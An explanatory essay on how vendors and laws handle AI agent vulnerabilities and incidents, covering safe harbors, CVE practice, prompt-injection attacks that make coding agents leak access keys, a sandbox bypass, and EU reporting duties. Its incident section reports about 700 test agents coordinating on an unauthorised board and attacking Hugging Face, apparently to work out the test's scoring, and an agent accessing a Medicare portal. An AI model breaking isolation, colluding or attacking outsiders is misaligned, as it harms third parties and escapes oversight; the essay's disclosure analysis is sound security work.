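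A researcher who carefully studies an attack that makes an agent forward private email has a good claim to the policy's protection, because the attack exposes a security flaw under almost any definition. The claim is weaker for someone who tests whether a bank's agent gives worse advice to customers with foreign names, since a biased agent may still be secure.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

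HackerOne tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A safe harbor is a promise not to pursue researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. HackerOne had introduced one for ordinary software in 2022. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt the new one promise to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised;
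- refrain from legal action over it;
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would restrict it;
- support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them over authorised research.

The promise to treat research as authorised is probably the most valuable, because computer misuse laws depend heavily on permission. But it applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. If Google adopted the safe harbor, our researcher could test Google's agent with more confidence, but she would have no new protection when she tested OpenAI's. If her attack reached an email provider's servers, the provider could still sue her, and Google could support her but couldn't make the provider drop the case.

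A company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges either, but it can say that it gave permission, which would make a conviction for unauthorised access to its own systems much harder to get.

Adoption is voluntary and open to HackerOne's customers, who can display a banner on their profiles. Neither Help Net Security nor CyberScoop named a company that had adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop in time for its article. A researcher should look for the banner before she starts and save a dated copy of the terms, because a company can withdraw them. In *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, Simpson (2026) recounts that in 2020, when MIT researchers found flaws in the mobile voting app Voatz, the company denied the findings and removed its legal protections for independent researchers. HackerOne then removed Voatz from its platform.

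Some companies write their own rules. Anthropic's disclosure policy expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. This rule works well for ordinary software, where one successful attack is usually proof enough. How it applies is less clear when an attack on an agent works only some of the time. One success shows that the vulnerability exists, but measuring the success rate may take a hundred attempts. It would be sensible to ask Anthropic before running that many.

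Simpson argues that legal uncertainty keeps researchers from reporting, and cites a survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Sixty per cent of the researchers surveyed named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. The survey dates from 2016, before both the Justice Department's policy and AI agents. Ninety-two per cent of the same researchers had used some form of coordinated disclosure, which suggests that the worry seldom stopped them from reporting altogether. Those who went public instead had often done so after communication with the vendor broke down, so vendors could probably prevent some of these cases by replying to researchers.

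### Microsoft's threat and retreat

In the spring of 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published exploits for six unpatched vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Microsoft responded with *A shared responsibility* (2026), which The Stack's *Microsoft looks to turn down temperature amid ongoing Nightmare Eclypse spat* dates to 27 May. Microsoft listed the six vulnerabilities without naming the researcher and called the release of code for unpatched vulnerabilities "never justifiable". It also said its Digital Crimes Unit would continue bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity".

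Many researchers read this as a threat. Microsoft hadn't said it would take anyone in particular to court, and "those that enable" could mean people who sell tools to criminals. But two sentences earlier, it had complained about disclosures that put code "into the hands of bad actors", so the researcher had good reason to think he was included.

HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher* quotes two former Microsoft employees. Kevin Beaumont called the legal threat "a new low", though he didn't support the researcher's actions. Katie Moussouris predicted that researchers would stop trusting the company. She had announced in 2010 that Microsoft was dropping the term "responsible disclosure", and she objected to the return of the word "responsible". HotHardware's writer was more sympathetic to Microsoft and argued that coordinated disclosure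 exists only because companies like it pay for private reports.

Microsoft backed down on 1 June. Its new statement, quoted in The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*, said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing security research, but would still work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and caused real harm to customers. Microsoft posted the statement on social media, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft threatened legal action, and this researcher just dropped a new Windows* reported in August that the original post was still online.

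The common account is roughly right, although Microsoft only implied the threat and backed down with a reservation. The claim that Microsoft sued the researcher is false. In September he revealed that he was Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft's security response centre, and admitted that he had lied about the lawsuit, according to Xakep's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026). Naceri had gone to court himself to challenge his dismissal, and lost.

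It is unclear whether he told Microsoft about the vulnerabilities before publishing them. Simpson reports that he said he had, but Microsoft says nobody shared the details beforehand. He also alleged that Microsoft had deleted the account he used for reporting. Microsoft replied that it doesn't remove such accounts and couldn't tell which one he meant. Given his admission about the lawsuit, his word alone isn't strong evidence for any of this. But Microsoft conceded that some of its dealings with researchers "have fallen short".

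Microsoft made its legal threat in response to the six disclosures, so the threat can't have caused them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave nonetheless call the disclosures a reminder of what happens when vendors overreach with legal threats or break their promises. Broken promises might have caused the disclosures, but most of the evidence that promises were broken comes from Naceri.

Simpson argues more convincingly that talk of criminal cases makes honest researchers hesitate to come forward. This argument doesn't depend on Naceri's honesty, because thousands of researchers with no grievance against Microsoft could read the same post. Whether any of them reported less as a result is unknown. Naceri claimed that others had begun to give him their vulnerabilities, which would support Simpson's argument if true.

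The threat didn't stop Naceri, who released further exploits in August and September. He was already in a bitter dispute with the company, so a vague warning gave him little reason to hold back. A researcher with a career to protect may well take such a warning more seriously. If she wants to test one of Microsoft's agents, she should get permission in writing, since the June statement described only what Microsoft intended at the time.

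## What companies tell the public afterwards

After fixing a vulnerability, a vendor can publish an advisory and a CVE record, mention the problem in its release notes, or release the new version without disclosing the problem, which security researchers call a silent fix. The new version is equally safe in each case, but after a silent fix, customers can't tell whether they had been exposed.

### What an advisory and a CVE make possible

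Suppose a vulnerability in a coding agent let outsiders steal a company's access tokens between October and March. If the vendor publishes an advisory and a CVE record, the company's administrator can:

- find the computers that still run an affected version, usually with a scanner that compares installed software with CVE records;
- use the severity score to decide how urgently to update them;
- search the logs from October to March for signs of theft;
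- replace every token the agent could reach.

When a company fixes a flaw without announcing it, computers that update automatically get the new version, but users don't know to take other steps, such as replacing their tokens. A token stolen in February may still work in April, because fixing the agent doesn't change the token.

The record for the Gemini CLI flaw that Google rated 10.0 shows what information administrators receive. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected versions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) adds an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA found no known attacks so far, but judged that attackers could automate them and that the technical impact would be total. An administrator with many updates to install could reasonably start with this one.

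Records can also be late and inconsistent. Google's advisory came out on 24 April 2026 and the CVE record on 24 June. On version 3 of the standard severity scale, the GitHub Advisory Database gives the flaw 10.0, while INCIBE lists 7.8. A company that treats only scores above 9 as emergencies would not treat this flaw as one if it relied on INCIBE's entry.

### Services that the vendor updates itself

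When an agent runs only on the vendor's computers, customers have no old version to search for and nothing to install, so a CVE record might only waste administrators' time. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) follows this reasoning. The company generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers. The policy also excludes jailbreaks and other model safety problems.

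A company can reasonably stay quiet about a flaw that nobody could have exploited before the fix. If someone could have exploited it, customers may still need to replace tokens and check logs. The CVE catalogue accepts records for services that only their owner can update, and has a special tag for them. In 2024 Microsoft announced that it would publish CVEs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, and Google Cloud adopted a similar policy later that year.

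### Guan's three reports

Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found that outsiders could hijack three agents that work on GitHub projects: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. An attacker could use prompt injection to make them reveal a project's access keys. Guan published his findings on 15 April 2026, after working on the Google and GitHub agents with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account, which gives these replies:

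| Vendor | Reward | Reply to Guan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | The product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and updated the security advice in the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | First "a known issue", later an "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

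The detail about Google's change comes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan explained it to SecurityWeek after publication.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and rated the problem 9.4 out of 10. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first closed his report because it couldn't reproduce the attack. It reopened the report after Guan used the product's own code to show that the defences he had got past were meant to stop this kind of theft.

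GitHub hadn't finished fixing the problem in Copilot Agent, so its customers had more reason to want a warning, even though a vendor might think a CVE unnecessary for a product it runs itself.

This justification is weaker for Anthropic's and Google's products, because each project that uses them chooses which version to run. Many projects deliberately stay on one version so that a malicious update can't reach them. Those projects don't receive a fix until somebody changes the version number, and without a CVE, their scanners won't flag the old version.

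Anthropic could answer that it had documented the risk, which raises the earlier question of what counts as a vulnerability. But it updated the documentation after Guan's report, and people rarely reread documentation for software they have already installed.

A CVE record could also have misled administrators if it had listed the new version as safe, because they might have updated and stopped worrying. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix. A useful advisory would have included Guan's recommendation to give the agent only the tools and keys it needs. It could also have included the check that Elad Meged suggested to Help Net Security, which is to trace where an agent's output goes next and whether a later step with greater permissions will trust it.

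Google published a Gemini CLI advisory nine days after Guan's post, but it concerns a different flaw and credits other researchers. Anyone searching for Guan's finding could easily mistake this advisory for one about that finding.

### The Claude Code sandbox

Guan's next complaint was about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sandbox is meant to limit which internet addresses it can reach. He found a way to make the agent connect to an address the user hadn't approved. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the flaw was present from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available.

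Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own staff had already found the flaw. The company had put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and released it in Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Users had been exposed for 162 days by the time of the release. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate and, according to Guan, neither assigned a CVE nor mentioned the flaw in the release notes.

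If the dates are right, Anthropic had a good reason to call the report a duplicate. But finding a flaw first doesn't justify keeping quiet about it after the fix. The silence also did little to protect customers, since attackers could have found the fix in public code four days before Claude Code users received it.

Flaws that a vendor finds itself are probably the easiest to fix silently, because no outside researcher is waiting to publish. OpenAI's CVE policy covers only vulnerabilities found outside its standard internal security processes. Customers need the same warning about flaws found internally, because an attacker could find them too.

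An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE. When a user set the sandbox to block all outgoing connections, it allowed all of them. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025. The CVE named the sandbox library inside Claude Code, not Claude Code itself. Guan objected that most users had never heard of the library and received no warning.

Anthropic's choice was consistent with the CVE Program's rule on shared code, but the company could also have published an advisory for Claude Code users that cited the library's identifier. An administrator searching for "Claude Code" would then have found the advisory.

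Some users learned of the flaw Guan reported through a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team. The notice, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, told them to update and to limit the agent's access to sensitive data. It cites SecurityWeek's article as its source. If Guan had not complained publicly, ThaiCERT would probably have had nothing to pass on.

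Anthropic's products have since appeared in the catalogue under their own names. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records another sandbox flaw, listed on 24 July, this time under Claude Code. Four days later, the CVE Program authorised Anthropic to assign identifiers for its own software and services, as Callahan reports in Forkast News. This should make identifiers quicker to obtain, but it also lets Anthropic decide first whether a flaw in its own product deserves one.

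Open-source maintainers also make some fixes silently. According to Anthropic's dashboard at the time, they had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May 2026. Nine of those 97 had neither a CVE nor a GitHub advisory.

### Searching the CVE catalogue for MCP

Even when a vendor does publish a CVE, people have to be able to find it. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the catalogue for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" in records from January 2025 to February 2026. They found 119 records, and only 24 survived their checks:

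| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Search by keyword | | 119 |
| Remove duplicates and reserved or rejected entries | 11 | 108 |
| Remove records where "MCP" means something else | 72 | 36 |
| Remove records that mention MCP only in passing | 8 | 28 |
| Remove incomplete or unconfirmed records | 4 | 24 |

Most of the unwanted records appeared because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare. An administrator who sets up an alert for "MCP" would spend much of her time reading about unrelated products.

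He and colleagues asked two researchers to check 30 of the excluded records. They report that both researchers approved every exclusion, but also that the two agreed 96.7 per cent of the time, which would mean they disagreed about one record. Either way, the check found few mistakes. It couldn't find records that never use the words "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol", because the original search would have missed them.

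Of the 24 vulnerabilities, 11 were in tool servers, eight in the programs that connect to them, and five in kits for building either. Eighteen involved software that failed to check its input properly. These are mostly familiar programming mistakes, and attackers can exploit many of them without fooling a model. Three of the vulnerabilities were in a tool server that Anthropic publishes, so the company was assigning CVEs to flaws in some of its agent software before Guan's complaints.

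Twenty-one of the 24 were rated high or critical in severity. This doesn't show that MCP software is unusually dangerous, because vendors may not request identifiers for minor flaws. OpenAI, for instance, reserves identifiers for "important security issues".

The dates are less useful. The dataset places 14 of the vulnerabilities in January 2025 because their source records gave only the year and the software filled in 1 January. Seven more are dated January 2026, and some of those may have the same problem. CVE records normally include an exact publication date, so the missing dates may come from how the data was collected. Until they are restored, a graph of the dataset by month will exaggerate the number of MCP vulnerabilities in January.

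The figure of 24 is also not an estimate of how many vulnerabilities MCP software has. One researcher later filed the 68 tool-server advisories described in *Exposed by Design*. The count omits silent fixes and most adversarial servers, since a server that harms its users on purpose isn't a vulnerability in anyone's product. He and colleagues don't claim the dataset is complete, and they maintain a newer version that goes beyond the February snapshot.

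### Manifold's ledger of incidents

CVE records describe weaknesses. They don't normally cover what happened when an agent caused harm without an attacker, or how long its owner took to admit it. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has tried to fill this gap with a ledger of incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 cases on 30 October 2026.

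Incidents qualified if they were publicly reported and involved an agent taking a harmful action that its operator hadn't intended. They date from July 2025 to September 2026 and range from agents escaping a sandbox to attacks on software supply chains. Half the disclosures came within 70 days of the agent's first harmful action.

The root cause was fully disclosed in only 24 per cent of the cases (about 14), and the exact model and version were public in 12 per cent (about seven). Manifold also checked what it calls core details of an agent's setup, including its model, standing instructions and reasoning settings, and found that 92 per cent weren't fully revealed.

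Manifold sells security products, so it benefits if companies believe that agents are dangerous and that nobody tells them enough. Its staff also had to judge whether a report "fully" disclosed a root cause, and another reader might be more generous. There is less room for judgement about whether a report names a model.

The ledger probably makes disclosure look faster than it is, because it can't include incidents that companies have kept secret. If 20 such incidents existed, the median for all 79 would be the fortieth-shortest delay instead of the thirtieth. Recent incidents add to this bias, because one from September could enter the October ledger only if somebody disclosed it within two months.

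However, Manifold counts the 70 days from the agent's first harmful action, which an operator may take weeks to notice. The figure can therefore include time before the company knew about the harm. To separate slow detection from slow disclosure, the ledger would also need the date each operator found out.

Companies have some reason to withhold an agent's standing instructions, which may help attackers or competitors. They have a less obvious reason to hide the version of a widely available model. AI developers told the makers of FLARE-AI that they need this information from people who report flaws. Other customers also need it to find out whether they are running the same version.

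Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but accepted that the right delay depends on the incident and on how long repairs take. Jack Nelson, who heads security at the software company Ivanti, suggested CVE disclosures as an imperfect model for incident reports and said companies may need to contact the software's users before telling the public.

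### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much it matters who reports what happened and to whom. In the better documented one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
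| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports |

Hugging Face told the public within five days of the start of the attack. Its customers could begin checking their accounts, but OpenAI had not yet explained why the attack had happened, and the detailed reports took 46 days.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explained much more in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

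This is useful to anyone who runs many agents at once. They can look for places where agents might leave each other messages, and stop assuming that a test designed to have no internet access really has none. It is less useful to a company that wants to know whether the same agents visited its servers, because the company would need addresses, times and other signs of the attack to check. The investigation was also brief, according to METR's title, so it may not have found every cause.

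In the second incident, in June, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report about it on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later, depending on the exact date of the incident. Even 72 days is longer than the median in Manifold's ledger, and it covers only the time until the government knew.

During those months, the people responsible for the portal had no report to prompt them to search its logs, and some organisations delete their logs after 90 days. They would have needed to know which accounts the agent used and whether it had read anybody's records. A private report can give one government this information, but it can't help a hospital or another country's health service with a similar portal unless somebody passes it on.

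In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack and had its own customers to warn, so the public didn't have to wait for OpenAI to disclose it. When the victim doesn't notice an attack, the agent's operator may be the only one who can start the disclosure process.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Two European laws require some companies to report, mostly to officials. One, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Its Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, too late to cover either summer incident.

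Under Article 14, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it. It has 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident that affects the product's security, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

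The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The authorities can inform the public themselves if doing so is necessary to prevent or limit a severe incident or is otherwise in the public interest.

Guan's demonstrations wouldn't have triggered these duties, because an honest researcher's test isn't a malicious attack. But from 11 December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, manufacturers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. They must describe the flaw, its severity and its effects, and explain how users can recognise an affected product and protect themselves. If they can justify a delay, they may wait to publish until users have had a chance to install the fix.

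This rule makes no exception for flaws the manufacturer found itself, so a silent fix like the one in Claude Code's sandbox would be hard to defend under it. But the rule mostly covers products that go on sale after that date, and the Act may not cover an agent that exists only as an online service.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, whether or not an attacker caused them. These incidents include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that sorts emergency calls would count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent wouldn't.

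The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

These duties will have little practical effect for some time. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

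| Duty | Applies from | Who must be told | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | National security team, ENISA and affected users | Only what users, the company or the authorities make public |
| Cyber Resilience Act: fixed vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 | The public | A description, the severity and advice for users |
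| AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Nothing automatically |

Neither law fits the Hugging Face attack well. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly protects people who use a product, and Hugging Face was the target of OpenAI's agents, not their user. Article 73 can protect outsiders, but only from high-risk systems.

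Article 55 of the AI Act comes closer. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". It's debatable whether a break-in at one company does enough damage to count as serious, and the reports don't automatically become public either.
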